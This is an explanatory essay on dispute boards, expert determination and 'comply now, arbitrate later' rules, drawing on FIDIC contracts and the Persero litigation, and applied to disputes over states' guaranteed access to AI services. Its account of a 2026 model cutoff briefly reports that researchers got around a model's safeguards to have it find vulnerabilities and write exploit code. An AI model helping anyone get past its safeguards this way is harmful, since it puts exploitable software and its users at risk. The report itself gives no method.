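# Dispute boards and expert determination for technical disputes between states

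## What dispute boards, experts and arbitrators do, and what an AI cutoff claim is

Dispute boards and expert determination give quick answers to technical disagreements between parties who must keep dealing with each other. A dispute board is one or three independent people, named in a contract, who help prevent disputes and decide or advise on those that arise. In expert determination, the parties put one defined question to a specialist, whose answer is usually final. Large construction projects in many countries use one or both.

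Dispute boards and expert determination exist because some disputes cannot wait for a full hearing. Suppose a contractor is halfway through building a dam and hits rock far weaker than the owner's survey showed. The contractor asks for more money and six more months. The owner replies that the rock is as described and the drilling was careless. An arbitration over a project of that size commonly takes two years or more, and the spring floods will reach the unfinished wall long before then. Or suppose one government has promised another a supply of advanced AI, and the receiving state's cyber-defence agency finds that the service has stopped working. The provider blames a security flaw, but the receiving state suspects this is a pretext. In each case specialists could probably establish the central fact in weeks, but the legal dispute may last for years, and somebody has to decide what happens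 in the meantime.

### Who decides, and who can undo the decision

Dispute boards, experts and arbitrators differ in who appoints them, what they decide, whether their decisions bind immediately, and who can reverse those decisions. The usual arrangements are as follows, though contracts and national laws vary.

| | Who appoints | What they decide | Does it bind at once? | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
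| Dispute board | The parties, often at the start of the project | Disputes under the contract, as they come up | Yes if the board decides; no if it only recommends | Arbitrators or a court, looking at the whole dispute afresh |
| Expert | The parties, or an institution they have named | One defined technical or valuation question | Yes, and usually for good | A court or tribunal, on narrow grounds |
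| Arbitral tribunal | The parties, often one arbitrator each plus a chair | The whole legal dispute, facts and law | Yes, once the tribunal issues its award | A national court, mainly for procedural defects |
| National court | The state | Any legal claim within its jurisdiction | Usually, though an appeal can suspend the judgment | A higher court |

Dispute boards and experts both decide quickly, but a board's mistakes are easier to correct. If the dam's board orders the owner to pay $10 million, the owner has to pay now but can ask arbitrators to order the money back later. Lawyers call such a decision binding but not final. If the contract sends the same question to an expert, the owner has to pay and normally cannot challenge the decision unless it can show, for example, fraud or a manifest error, meaning a mistake so obvious that it admits no difference of opinion. Expert determination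 therefore saves the cost of a second round, but a wrong answer does much more harm. That risk is tolerable for a narrow, measurable question, such as whether a turbine reaches its guaranteed output, but much harder to accept in a dispute about who pays for a two-year delay.

The same engineer could serve as a board member, expert or arbitrator, but would do a different job in each role. An arbitrator works much like a private judge, and bases the award on the evidence and argument each side presents. An expert asked about a turbine may simply inspect it and apply professional knowledge. The parties appoint a standing board at the outset and keep it in place, so its members have often visited the site several times before any dispute reaches them.

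Some dispute boards give nonbinding rulings, which neither party has to accept. This is the usual practice in the United States. The boards on Boston's Big Dig, a huge highway-tunnel project, worked this way, according to a review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering. Boards on international projects more often issue decisions, according to Glover (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Dispute Boards*. Under the standard contracts of FIDIC, the International Federation of Consulting Engineers, the parties must comply with those decisions promptly even if they object.

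### The Eisenhower Tunnel board

Dispute boards came out of American tunnelling. The U.S. National Committee on Tunneling Technology's *Better Contracting for Underground Construction* (1974) compared American and foreign practice and made 17 recommendations for better contracts. It blamed existing contracts for holding back new technology. Glover recounts that disputes and litigation were a large part of the problem, and one of the study's new proposals was a dispute board.

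Trouble with the first bore of the Eisenhower Tunnel, which takes Interstate 70 under the Continental Divide, gave Colorado its own reasons to try a review board. The bore opened in 1973, about two years late, after bad ground forced a redesign, and the state highway department paid around $50 million on contractors' claims. When the department took bids for a second bore on 8 August 1975, it wrote a three-member review board into the contract. The members were two engineers, Al Mathews and Charles McGraw, and a lawyer, Palmer King. Tunneling Online's *DRBs in Underground Construction* also treats this as the first such board on an underground project, though it gives the year as 1976.

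The board had little to do. King later recalled that "we went along for over two years with no problems." The contractor eventually brought four minor claims, the largest for $550,000. According to the Federal Highway Administration, the bore opened on 21 December 1979. King guessed that a court would not have resolved the same claims before 1985.

This is the record of one tunnel, and the main witness sat on the board. People who promote dispute boards still tell the story, and Glover was president of an association that promotes them when he retold it in 2025. Nobody can say how much of the fall from $50 million the board caused, and the comparison makes the board look better than it should. The second crew tunnelled through a mountain whose ground the first crew had already exposed, and the department had changed much else in the contract. It opened its records of the first job to every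 bidder, took on more of the risk of rising wages and material prices, and made the winning contractor lodge its pricing papers in a bank deposit box so that both sides could later check what the bid had assumed.

Another limit is that the Eisenhower board made recommendations, which either side could refuse. Its record is decent evidence that a trusted panel, present from the first day, helps keep quarrels small. But the record doesn't show whether a party will obey an order it dislikes, and an AI cutoff would depend on such obedience.

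### Access guarantees, escrowed weights and triggers

An access guarantee is a promise by a state or company that another state will keep receiving a specified AI service or amount of computing capacity. States may want one because a few rich countries and China do most AI development. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the worry that everyone else will depend on foreign systems while having little influence over them. It also lists reasons for the leading states to share, including stronger partnerships and a larger share of emerging markets at China's expense.

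A guarantee can also be one half of a bargain. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses the comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. In return, the nuclear states promise to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology, on condition that recipients accept inspections. An AI version might ask a country to forgo some kinds of development, or to accept monitoring of its computers, in exchange for access. Under the paper's scheme, penalties for serious violations would include loss of access to shared computing. Anyone judging a dispute would therefore have to decide whether a cutoff was a breach of the guarantee or a penalty that the guarantee allows.

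*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives two reasons to doubt a state's promise, although the promise it discusses is an American one not to use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival. The incentives to keep a promise may look large today but trivial to a country that AI has since made far stronger. Governments also change, so a sincere promise from one set of officials may mean little to the next. Both reasons seem to apply to promises of access too. When such a promise is under most strain, the receiving state will have the least leverage, and it will already have built its hospitals' software or its network defences around the service.

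One proposed safeguard is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and releases it only if a stated event occurs. Business customers have long used escrow for software. The supplier deposits its source code with an agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. For AI, the deposit would be the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A leading model has hundreds of billions to trillions of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Ordinarily the developer keeps the weights, and customers send requests over the internet to computers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can end the service in minutes. Whoever has a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model without asking anyone.

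The trigger is the event that releases the weights or opens some other remedy. If any interruption counts, a provider could lose its most valuable asset over a power failure, but if the trigger requires a final judgment, the receiving state may wait years for a model that is by then out of date. A panel that could quickly decide whether the trigger had occurred would ease this problem. However, a wrong finding would be more serious than in a dispute over a dam, where an owner who overpays can get the money back. It would be harder to reverse because a state that has received the weights can keep a copy, whatever a tribunal later orders.

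Encryption might help with part of this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights during training so that nobody can run the model elsewhere without a key from an oversight body. The lock is meant to prevent unauthorised use, but a similar one could stop an escrow holder or a receiving state from opening the deposit early. It would not bring the weights back once someone had unlocked them. Patell and Guest place escrow among their speculative mechanisms, which depend partly on technology nobody has yet built. Weights are also of little use without enough chips to run them, and Europe has roughly a tenth of the operational AI computing capacity of the United States, according to *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026).

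A cutoff claim is the receiving state's claim that someone has stopped or reduced its access in breach of the guarantee. The state has to show both that the service stopped or was reduced and that the agreement did not permit this.

### The cutoff of June 2026

In early June 2026 the American developer Anthropic opened Project Glasswing, its programme for giving trusted defenders access to its strongest cybersecurity models, to European bodies including NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, the company received a government directive to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its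 latest AI models offline* (2026) had reported the shutdown by 10:30 that night.

The reason was technical. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and had used the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specifics and argued that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the demonstration. It also reported that the government's own AI testing centre agreed that the safeguards were very strong. Anthropic may well have been right, but the published tests came from the firm whose product was at stake, and no neutral body had the job of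 checking them. There was also no standard to check them against, since, as the company itself observed, governments have not agreed on when such a flaw should lead them to act.

The cutoff did not affect all users equally. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that ENISA lost access while two private firms, Dragos and Cisco, kept an earlier preview version of Mythos. On 26 June the government allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos again, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to both models returned the next day. Fable 5 came back with a new filter that Anthropic admitted would block more harmless coding requests than before. A receiving state with a guarantee could have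 asked whether the filtered model was still the service it had been promised.

No state brought a cutoff claim, and it is hard to see what basis one could have had. According to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, Europe's access came from a private company under a foreign government's licence, which that government could revoke at its discretion. Still, the episode makes the fear of a cutoff concrete. At about the same time, Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, called the volatility of American policy concerning.

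The interruption lasted 19 days. In that time, an arbitral tribunal would barely have been formed, and most dispute boards would still have been reading the parties' submissions.

### Why most of the evidence comes from contracts

States rarely agree in advance to obey outsiders on technical matters. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, can hear a case only if both sides have consented, and fewer than half of the UN's members have accepted its jurisdiction in general terms. The Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan is an exception because it lets an engineer called the Neutral Expert decide listed technical differences. Such exceptions are few, so most of what we know about how boards and experts perform comes from contracts between public bodies and companies.

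Such contracts have safeguards that a bargain between governments lacks. If a highway department ignores a binding decision, the contractor can usually go to arbitrators or a court and eventually collect. The contractor has a reason to comply too, because it wants to win the next job. No court can make a government switch an AI service back on for a foreign state. A promise from the company that runs the service is not much safer, because the company's own government can forbid it to keep the promise. Anthropic publicly disputed the June directive but obeyed it the same evening.

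## How a FIDIC dispute board is appointed and decides

A FIDIC dispute board usually hears a dispute only after an engineer has ruled on it. Under FIDIC's *Conditions of Contract for Construction* (2017), known as the Red Book, the owner hires a person or firm called the Engineer to run the contract on its behalf. Under FIDIC's 1987 contract, parties had to get the Engineer's decision on a dispute before they could go to arbitration. FIDIC began to provide for boards in 1995 and 1996, according to the *2024 Dispute Boards International Survey* (Nazzini and Macedo Moreira, 2024). Sir Vivian Ramsey, a former judge, explains in the survey's foreword that people had come to doubt whether an Engineer could be independent and impartial.

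FIDIC's *Conditions of Contract for Construction* (1999) provided for a Dispute Adjudication Board (DAB). In 2017 FIDIC renamed it the Dispute Avoidance/Adjudication Board (DAAB) and gave it more to do before a dispute arises.

### The Engineer goes first

Suppose the dam contractor hits weak rock and wants more money and six more months. Under the 2017 contract, it must notify the Engineer within 28 days of when it knew, or should have known, about the rock, and send full details within 84 days of the same date (42 days in the 1999 contract). The Engineer then has 42 days to help the two sides agree and, if they cannot, another 42 days to issue a "fair determination" with reasons. Under the 1999 contract, the Engineer had a single 42-day period for both, as the construction lawyer Robbie McCrea notes in *The 2017 FIDIC dispute resolution procedure*.

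The 2017 contract requires the Engineer to act neutrally at this stage, although the owner pays the Engineer's fees. If the Engineer misses the deadline, the claim counts as rejected, so the contractor can take it to the dispute board.

The determination binds both sides immediately. A party that disagrees has 28 days to give a notice of dissatisfaction to keep its right to challenge it. If neither side gives notice in time, the determination becomes final, a rule that FIDIC added in 2017. After giving notice, the party has 42 days to take the dispute to the board. If everyone uses all the time available, the claim reaches the board 238 days after the contractor hit the rock. Two states would have no shared Engineer, so an agreement between them could avoid most of this delay.

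### Choosing the members

The parties should appoint the board long before they refer a dispute to it. The 2017 form gives them 28 days from when the contractor receives the Letter of Acceptance, which accepts its bid, unless they agree on another period. The 1999 form suggested 28 days from the official start of work.

A board has three members by default but can have one instead. For a board of three, each side picks one member, whom the other side must approve. The parties then consult those two members and agree on a third, who chairs the board. They choose from a list of names in the contract, and neither side can later dismiss a member on its own.

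A party that expects to lose disputes has a reason to block the board's formation, so FIDIC lets an outsider make the appointment if, for example, one side refuses to pick a member, rejects the other side's choice, or does not sign the members' agreement within 14 days of a request. Under amendments that FIDIC (2022) brought into force on 1 January 2023, the outsider is FIDIC's President, or someone the President names, unless the parties agree otherwise. This official also sets the members' fees, and neither side can contest the appointment.

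Either party alone can ask FIDIC to make an appointment, and FIDIC chooses only from its own list of approved adjudicators. Courts may support this procedure. In November 2024, India's Supreme Court told a party to use the default procedure in the 1999 contract, according to a table of cases by the law firm Howard Kennedy (2025). A federation of consulting engineers is a fairly natural choice to appoint adjudicators for an owner and a contractor. It is harder to think of a body that both a leading AI power and a state that depends on it would trust to choose a panel.

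A party can still stall the appointment of a board. The 1999 contract did not make clear whether a party could go straight to arbitration when no board existed. McCrea describes two cases from 2014 in which Swiss and English courts treated the board as a compulsory step. The Swiss court eventually excused a contractor that had spent more than 18 months trying to set up a board, but the English court would not let the litigation go ahead until the board procedure was complete.

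The 2017 contract allows direct arbitration if there is no board and nobody is setting one up. McCrea reads this to mean that once the parties have begun to set up a board, they cannot abandon the process, however frustrating it becomes. Arbitrators can at least consider a party's failure to cooperate when they decide who pays the costs of the arbitration.

### Keeping members independent

Board members may not have a financial interest in the project beyond their fees. They must disclose past dealings with either side, including work on other dispute boards, and may not discuss future jobs with either side without permission. They also cannot serve as arbitrators on the same project.

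The original 2017 text excluded from the board anyone who had worked for either side in the previous ten years. The 2023 amendments cut this to five years and allowed exceptions for work that a member disclosed before the parties signed. The looser rule probably makes it easier to find members, because large projects draw on a limited number of engineers and lawyers. But it also allows members with more recent ties to one side.

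A party that doubts a member's independence has seven days to object after learning the relevant facts. The member has seven days to answer, and the party then has seven more to take the challenge to the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation that also administers arbitrations. The board keeps working in the meantime, but if the challenge succeeds, any decision the board made after the challenge reached the ICC is void.

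### Site visits and informal advice

A standing board meets the parties and visits the site at least every 140 days and normally no more than once every 70 days. The members receive progress reports, payment records and important letters, and write a short report within a week of each visit. Either side can also ask for an urgent meeting. If the board agrees that the matter is urgent, the members must make all reasonable efforts to meet the parties online within three days and, if they think a visit is necessary, to reach the site within another 14 days.

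These routine visits should account for much of a standing board's value. A member who saw the dam's foundations in March does not have to work out from photographs in November what they looked like. The law firm Fenwick Elliott notes that a board set up early can help as soon as a dispute arises.

The board can also help before there is a formal dispute. If both sides ask, it can discuss a problem with them informally, and it may invite them to ask. For instance, the members might tell the dam's owner and contractor that two more boreholes would probably settle the question of the rock. Neither side has to follow the advice, and the board can decide differently if the matter is later referred to it.

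McCrea worries about letting the same people help the parties settle and then decide the dispute. Someone who helps with a settlement may hear what each side would privately accept, and then has to rule as though they had not. In an English case, *Glencot v Ben Barrett*, a judge found that an adjudicator appeared biased after mediating between the same parties and hearing their settlement offers. FIDIC's rules reduce this risk by requiring both sides to be present at informal discussions, unless they agree otherwise. That prevents secret conversations, but a member may still form an opinion on incomplete evidence and be slow to change it.

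### From referral to arbitration

A party starts the formal process by sending the board its written case, with copies to the other side and the Engineer. Both sides must give the board the information and site access it needs, and both must carry on with the work. The board can investigate for itself, question people, rely on its members' own expertise and reopen anything the Engineer decided. It can also hire outside experts if the parties agree. It doesn't have to hold a hearing, and it can proceed if one side refuses to take part.

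The board has 84 days to give a written decision with reasons, unless it proposes another period and both sides agree. Two members can outvote the third. The board does not have to decide while its members' bills are overdue. The contractor pays these bills and claims half back from the owner. If the contractor doesn't pay, the owner must, so either side can keep the process going by temporarily covering the whole cost.

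Suppose the dam contractor refers its claim on 1 March 2027 and everyone uses all the time allowed.

| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | The board receives the claim |
| 84 | 24 May | The board gives its decision |
| 112 | 21 June | Last day for a notice of dissatisfaction |
| 140 | 19 July | Either side can start arbitration under the 2017 contract |
| 168 | 16 August | Either side can start arbitration under the 1999 contract |

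The last two dates differ because FIDIC cut the settlement period from 56 days in the 1999 contract to 28, as Pinsent Masons' *How construction disputes are resolved under the FIDIC Red Book* explains. The period starts with a notice of dissatisfaction, and the parties must use it to try to settle. Either side can start arbitration when it ends, even if nobody has tried to settle. A party that gives its notice the day after the decision can start arbitration on day 113.

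Both sides have to obey the decision from 24 May, even if one objects. If neither gives notice of an objection by 21 June, the decision becomes final and arbitrators cannot reopen it. A party can object to only part of a decision. For example, if the owner accepts the extra six months but contests the money, the extension becomes final and only the money goes to arbitration. In arbitration, both sides can bring new evidence and arguments, and the arbitrators can read the board's decision but do not have to follow it.

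If the board has given no decision by 24 May, either party can give a notice of dissatisfaction within the next 28 days and go to arbitration in the same way. Until then the Engineer's determination remains in force. The contract bars arbitration without a notice, so a party that misses this second deadline may lose its chance to arbitrate.

Taking 84 days to decide would be far too slow for a cutoff like the one in June 2026. The urgent meeting within three days and the board's power to order provisional relief would be more useful. But FIDIC designed these provisions for owners and contractors, and governments might not accept them.

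### What a standing board costs

Each member of a standing board receives a monthly retainer for staying informed and being available at 28 days' notice. Members also charge a daily fee for site visits, hearings and writing decisions, plus expenses, including business-class flights. The two parties split the total, and they owe the retainers even if no dispute arises. If three members each charged $3,000 a month, for example, the retainers alone would come to $432,000 on a four-year project.

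The main reason people give for not using a board is cost, followed by difficulty in enforcing decisions, according to Nazzini's foreword to the King's College London survey. He argues that users should treat the cost as risk management, because spending more at the start may avoid a much more expensive arbitration. That seems right for a large dam, where one arbitration could cost many times the board's retainers, but it is less convincing for a small or simple project.

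Pinsent Masons reports that parties in many Asian countries prefer other methods to dispute boards, partly because boards are expensive and too few people are available to serve on them. In the Middle East, where FIDIC contracts are common, many people regard the board as one more step before arbitration. Bates, Torres and Fowler, American lawyers who broadly favour boards, say that parties can manipulate the procedure.

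The cheaper alternative to a standing board is an ad hoc board, which the parties appoint once they have a dispute. In 1999 only the Red Book, one of FIDIC's three main contracts, required a standing board, appointed at the outset. The other two used ad hoc boards. Since 2017 all three have required standing boards. Individual respondents to Nazzini and Macedo Moreira's survey reported 1,692 boards, of which 1,165, or 68.9%, were standing boards (the survey's executive summary gives 69.9%). People who answer a questionnaire about dispute boards probably take them more seriously than the industry as a whole does, so the true share may be lower.

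Ramsey writes that parties frequently appoint ad hoc boards only at the end of a project. By then the members can no longer prevent disputes or see work that later stages have covered. The parties also have to agree on who will judge them when they are least inclined to agree. An AI agreement that waited until the first cutoff to appoint its panel would have the same problems and less time to solve them.

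Standing boards can also be suspected of bias, which Ramsey lists among the subjects practitioners regularly debate. Each side picks one of the three members and may hope that member will favor it. Members who earn much of their living from boards may want to please the party more likely to hire them again. On public works that is usually the owner, because it will build other dams. Years of site visits can also create loyalties. Disclosure rules are better at revealing past employment than these other sources of bias.

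### Boards that recommend and boards that decide

American standard rules reflect the country's preference for review boards, which only make recommendations. Fenwick Elliott (2015) compared six sets of rules and found that those of two American bodies, the American Arbitration Association and the Dispute Resolution Board Foundation, provide for review boards.

Neither side risks much when the board only makes a recommendation, so the hearing can be short and informal. A public agency may also find it easier to accept an outsider's advice than an outsider's orders, and it can show its auditors a favourable report to justify a payment. But Bates and colleagues note that some people see little point in a hearing if the loser can ignore the result. This is a strong objection for a cutoff claim, because the state or company that ended the service already has what it wants, and a recommendation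 would cause it only some embarrassment.

The ICC's Dispute Board Rules let the parties choose a review board, an adjudication board like FIDIC's, or a combined board that does both. A review board issues recommendations, but even these become binding if neither side objects within 30 days. A combined board normally issues recommendations too, but either side can ask it for a binding decision instead. If the other side opposes that request, the board decides which to issue, and must consider, among other things, whether the matter is urgent.

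The combined board may be the easiest of the three for governments to accept, because its decisions would bind them only in some cases. However, the ICC wrote its rules for commercial contracts, and a government may be unwilling to let a panel choose when to issue a binding decision instead of advice.

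## "Comply now, arbitrate later": decisions that bind before they are final

A binding decision is useful only if the losing party obeys it before arbitrators hear the case. Clause 20.4 of FIDIC's 1999 contract therefore requires both sides to "promptly give effect" to a board's decision "unless and until" a settlement or an arbitral award revises it. Lawyers call this "comply now, arbitrate later" or, when the decision concerns money, "pay now, argue later".

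The rule requires the parties to carry out the board's decision promptly, even after a notice of dissatisfaction, and to repay or undo what was done if arbitrators reverse it. The 1999 clause does not set out this last duty separately. It follows from the arbitrators' power to "open up, review and revise" the decision, which lets them order repayment.

A board's decision also goes further than an interim measure, which preserves the parties' position until the tribunal decides the dispute. The board decides who is right on the evidence it has, and the parties must comply with its decision until arbitrators replace it.

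### Why obey a decision that may be wrong?

The argument for the rule has three premises: keeping the project going matters more in the short run than getting the answer right, arbitrators can correct mistakes later, and delay favours the stronger party. All three are true of most payment disputes on an active building site but are less reliable elsewhere.

Contractors buy materials and pay workers before the owner pays them, so one large unpaid claim can stop a project. In *PT Perusahaan Gas Negara (Persero) TBK v CRW Joint Operation* (2015), the Singapore Court of Appeal endorsed a trial judge's observation that contractors in effect lend money to owners and usually have weaker finances. In *The Gap in Sub-Clause 20.7 of the 1999 FIDIC Contracts* (2005), the engineer and arbitrator Nael Bunni described a contractor that has to abandon a good case because it can't afford the arbitration.

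This reasoning is strongest while work is under way. Once the contractor has finished, late payment still hurts it but no longer delays the dam. The reasoning also assumes that only one side depends on quick performance. The arbitrator Christopher Seppälä, in *Proposal for Enforcement of Agreements of the Parties* (2024), points out that a contractor needs the owner's money to do its job, while an owner does not depend on the contractor in the same way. A dispute between states over an AI cutoff might be less one-sided. A wrongful interruption would harm the receiving state, but if the provider had found a real security flaw, keeping the service running could also do harm.

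Arbitrators can correct a mistaken payment fairly well. If the contractor can still pay, an owner can recover an overpayment with interest three years later and lose little. Other mistakes are harder to reverse. If a board wrongly tells the owner to let the contractor build a dam on a disputed foundation, arbitrators may award damages two years later, but the dam will already have been built there.

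Delay favours whichever party already holds the thing in dispute, which is not always the stronger party. A multinational contractor that has been overpaid can exploit a slow process against a small town. Speed can also be unfair, since a claimant may prepare its case for months and leave the other side only weeks to answer. Still, the premise about delay probably applies to an AI cutoff better than the other two premises do, because the provider controls the service during the dispute.

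### The gap in clause 20.7

The 1999 contract made the duty to comply clear, but not how a party could enforce it. Most countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, under which their courts enforce foreign arbitral awards. As Gould explains in *Enforcing a Dispute Board's decision*, a dispute board's decision is not an award, so the Convention does not cover it. A contractor that wants to seize an owner's assets abroad usually needs arbitrators to turn the board's decision into an award first.

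Clause 20.7 let a party refer a failure to comply with a decision directly to arbitration, but only if the decision had become final because neither side had objected in time. It did not mention decisions that were binding but not final, so an owner could argue that its notice of dissatisfaction prevented direct referral.

On that reading, the contractor had to take the owner's failure to comply back to the board as a new dispute. Repeating the whole procedure could take 168 days, and only then could the contractor ask arbitrators for what the board had already ordered. The contractor could instead claim damages for breach of contract, but Bunni thought these of little immediate value because they might come much later.

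The gap seems to have been an accident. Under FIDIC's 1977 contract, a party could enforce even a final decision only through local courts, and FIDIC fixed this in 1987. Seppälä, who helped with the 1987 drafting, later explained that nobody had thought it necessary to mention decisions that were not yet final. A notice of dissatisfaction already allowed the dispute to go to arbitration, so the drafters assumed that the arbitrators could also deal with a party's failure to comply.

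### The Persero litigation

The gap delayed one group of contractors by more than six years. In 2006 PGN, a listed, state-owned Indonesian gas company, hired CRW, a group of three Indonesian companies, to build part of a gas pipeline from South Sumatra to West Java. The contract was a modified version of FIDIC's 1999 form. CRW later asked for extra payment for 13 changes to the work, and the parties took the dispute to a one-member board.

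PGN accepted all the board's decisions except one, which ordered it to pay $17,298,834.57. PGN gave a notice of dissatisfaction within days and refused to pay. The parties had agreed to arbitrate in Singapore, so the Singapore courts heard the challenges to the arbitrators' awards.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 November 2008 | The board issues its written decision for CRW |
| 24 November 2009 | Arbitrators order PGN to pay immediately, by two votes to one |
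| 2010 | Singapore's High Court sets aside the award |
| 13 July 2011 | The Court of Appeal agrees with the High Court |
| 28 October 2011 | CRW starts a second arbitration |
| 22 May 2013 | A majority of the new tribunal orders PGN to pay while the case continues |
| 2014 | The High Court upholds the 2013 award |
| 25 September 2014 | The tribunal rejects two parts of CRW's claim, worth about $3.7 million |
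| 27 May 2015 | The Court of Appeal upholds the 2013 award, by two votes to one |

In *CRW Joint Operation v PT Perusahaan Gas Negara (Persero) TBK* (2011), CRW lost the first round of litigation against Perusahaan Gas Negara (PGN) because it had asked the arbitrators only to enforce the dispute board's decision. The Singapore Court of Appeal held that the tribunal could not issue a final award without considering whether the board was right. It also found that PGN had not had a real opportunity to defend itself. But the court added that PGN had to pay in the meantime, and that a tribunal could order this in an interim award if it went on to decide the underlying dispute.

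CRW followed that advice in its second arbitration, though not everyone thought the advice was sound. In *Untangling the Enforcement of DAB Decisions* (2014), Butera agreed that the first award could not stand but called the judges' reference to a "settled practice" of such interim awards "highly problematic".

In 2015 a differently composed court took a broader view. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon and Justice Quentin Loh reasoned that a notice of dissatisfaction covers disagreement with both the amount and the duty to pay it now. Arbitrators can rule on immediate payment separately, and doubts about the amount are no defence. The arbitrators' ruling on immediate payment is permanent, because PGN should have paid promptly whatever they later decide about the amount. A later award changes only how much one side finally owes the other. On this reasoning, the first tribunal was entitled to act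 as it did in 2009.

Justice Chan Sek Keong dissented, although he agreed that PGN had clearly broken the contract by not paying. He thought CRW should have sued in court, because the contract gave arbitrators no power to enforce the board's decision before reviewing it. He also considered the 2013 award provisional, citing the tribunal's 2014 ruling, which expressly "revises" it. Singapore law does not let courts enforce provisional awards.

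The majority's reading fits the purpose of the contract better, since a duty to pay promptly means little if nobody can enforce it promptly. But Chan, dissenting, questioned whether CRW could still collect the full $17.3 million and give back the difference later, when the tribunal had already reduced the sum to about $13.6 million by May 2015. The majority's reading seems to allow this until the tribunal had settled the final account. Chan also noted that if PGN had no assets in Singapore, CRW would have to start enforcement proceedings in Indonesia or elsewhere.

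PGN had some reason to distrust the board, because the board member had drafted a witness statement for one of CRW's witnesses. The tribunal found neither collusion nor bad faith, but it remarked that drafting statements for a party may not have been advisable. A party that distrusts the board has more reason to fight a duty to obey it. The arbitrators' later cut of about a fifth also suggests that PGN's objections had some substance.

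Almost everyone who ruled on the case agreed that PGN should have paid at once, but they disagreed about who could make it pay and by what procedure. That question would be harder to answer under any agreement between states. PGN was a company that had accepted arbitration, and a court could seize its assets, whereas governments can usually claim immunity for property they use for public purposes.

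### How FIDIC closed the gap

On 1 April 2013, during CRW's second arbitration, FIDIC issued guidance for users of the 1999 contract. FIDIC said that a party could go straight to arbitration over a failure to comply with a decision, even if the decision was not yet final, and suggested new wording for clause 20.7. PGN objected that the guidance came years after it had signed its contract. The 2015 majority replied that FIDIC had only made explicit what the contract already implied.

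FIDIC put the rule into the contract itself in 2017. Under Clause 21.7, if one party fails to comply with any board decision, "whether binding or final and binding", the other can go directly to arbitration without returning to the board or waiting for the settlement period to pass. Arbitrators can use a summary or other fast procedure and order compliance through an interim measure or an award. If the decision is not final, their order must reserve both parties' rights in the underlying dispute.

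This settles most of what the Singapore judges disagreed about, but a contract cannot change a country's arbitration law, so a court may still refuse to enforce an order it regards as provisional. Seppälä therefore recommends that arbitrators issue an award rather than an interim measure. In his view, they are enforcing a right the winner already has under the contract, not protecting one still in doubt.

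The clause also sets no deadline for the arbitrators. Seppälä suggests using the ICC's expedited rules and aiming for an award within six months. These rules normally apply only to disputes of up to $2 million or $3 million, depending on the date of the arbitration agreement. By the end of 2022, tribunals had issued 269 awards under them, 67% at or around the deadline. He thinks even six months will often be too long for a project still under construction, and notes that other institutions have adopted or considered a three-month limit. Three months would still be almost five times as long as the AI cutoff of June 2026 lasted.

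The winner can also put pressure on the other side without going to arbitration. According to Pinsent Masons' *How the FIDIC Red Book handles enforcing dispute adjudication board decisions*, a contractor may slow or suspend its work if the owner does not comply. An owner may draw on the contractor's performance security, typically a bank's promise to pay if the contractor fails to perform. Either side may also be able to terminate the contract. These remedies are faster than arbitration, but a contractor that has already finished its work cannot use suspension.

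### The British statutory version

In Britain the duty to pay first comes from statute and applies whatever the contract says. The Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996 gives the parties to most construction contracts a right to take a dispute to an adjudicator at any time. The adjudicator has 28 days from the referral to decide, plus 14 more if the party that brought the dispute agrees. Any longer extension needs both parties' consent. The decision binds the parties until a court, arbitrators or a settlement finally resolves the dispute.

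The courts backed the system early. In *Macob v Morrison* (1999), the losing company argued that the adjudicator's decision did not bind it because he had acted unfairly. Mr Justice Dyson enforced the decision anyway. He held that Parliament had wanted a quick, provisional answer, and that a party could not avoid paying simply by challenging the decision's validity.

*Bouygues v Dahl-Jensen* (2000) went further, because the adjudicator had plainly made a mistake. Bouygues, a main contractor, was holding back part of the price due to its subcontractor, Dahl-Jensen, until the work was complete, as is usual. The adjudicator counted that money as owed, although it was not yet payable, and ordered Bouygues to pay about £208,000. On a correct calculation, Dahl-Jensen would have paid Bouygues about £141,000. The Court of Appeal recognised the error but still held that the decision was binding, because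 the adjudicator had answered the question the parties gave him and they had agreed to follow his answer for the time being, even if it was wrong.

Courts are less willing to enforce a decision if the adjudicator answered a question the parties had not referred or treated a party unfairly. *2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom* (Nazzini and Godhe, 2024) examined 219 reported enforcement judgments by the specialist construction court since October 2011. The court enforced 77% of the decisions in full and 3% in part. It refused to enforce the other 20%, usually because the adjudicator lacked the power to decide the dispute or had followed an unfair procedure.

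These judgments probably understate how often companies comply, because most losing parties pay or settle before a judge rules, and those who fight to the end are likely to have stronger objections than average. But objections are common earlier in the process. In *Adjudication Update* (King, Cope and Churcher, 2026), one adjudicator reports that a party challenged his power to decide in 21 of the 39 cases that did not end early.

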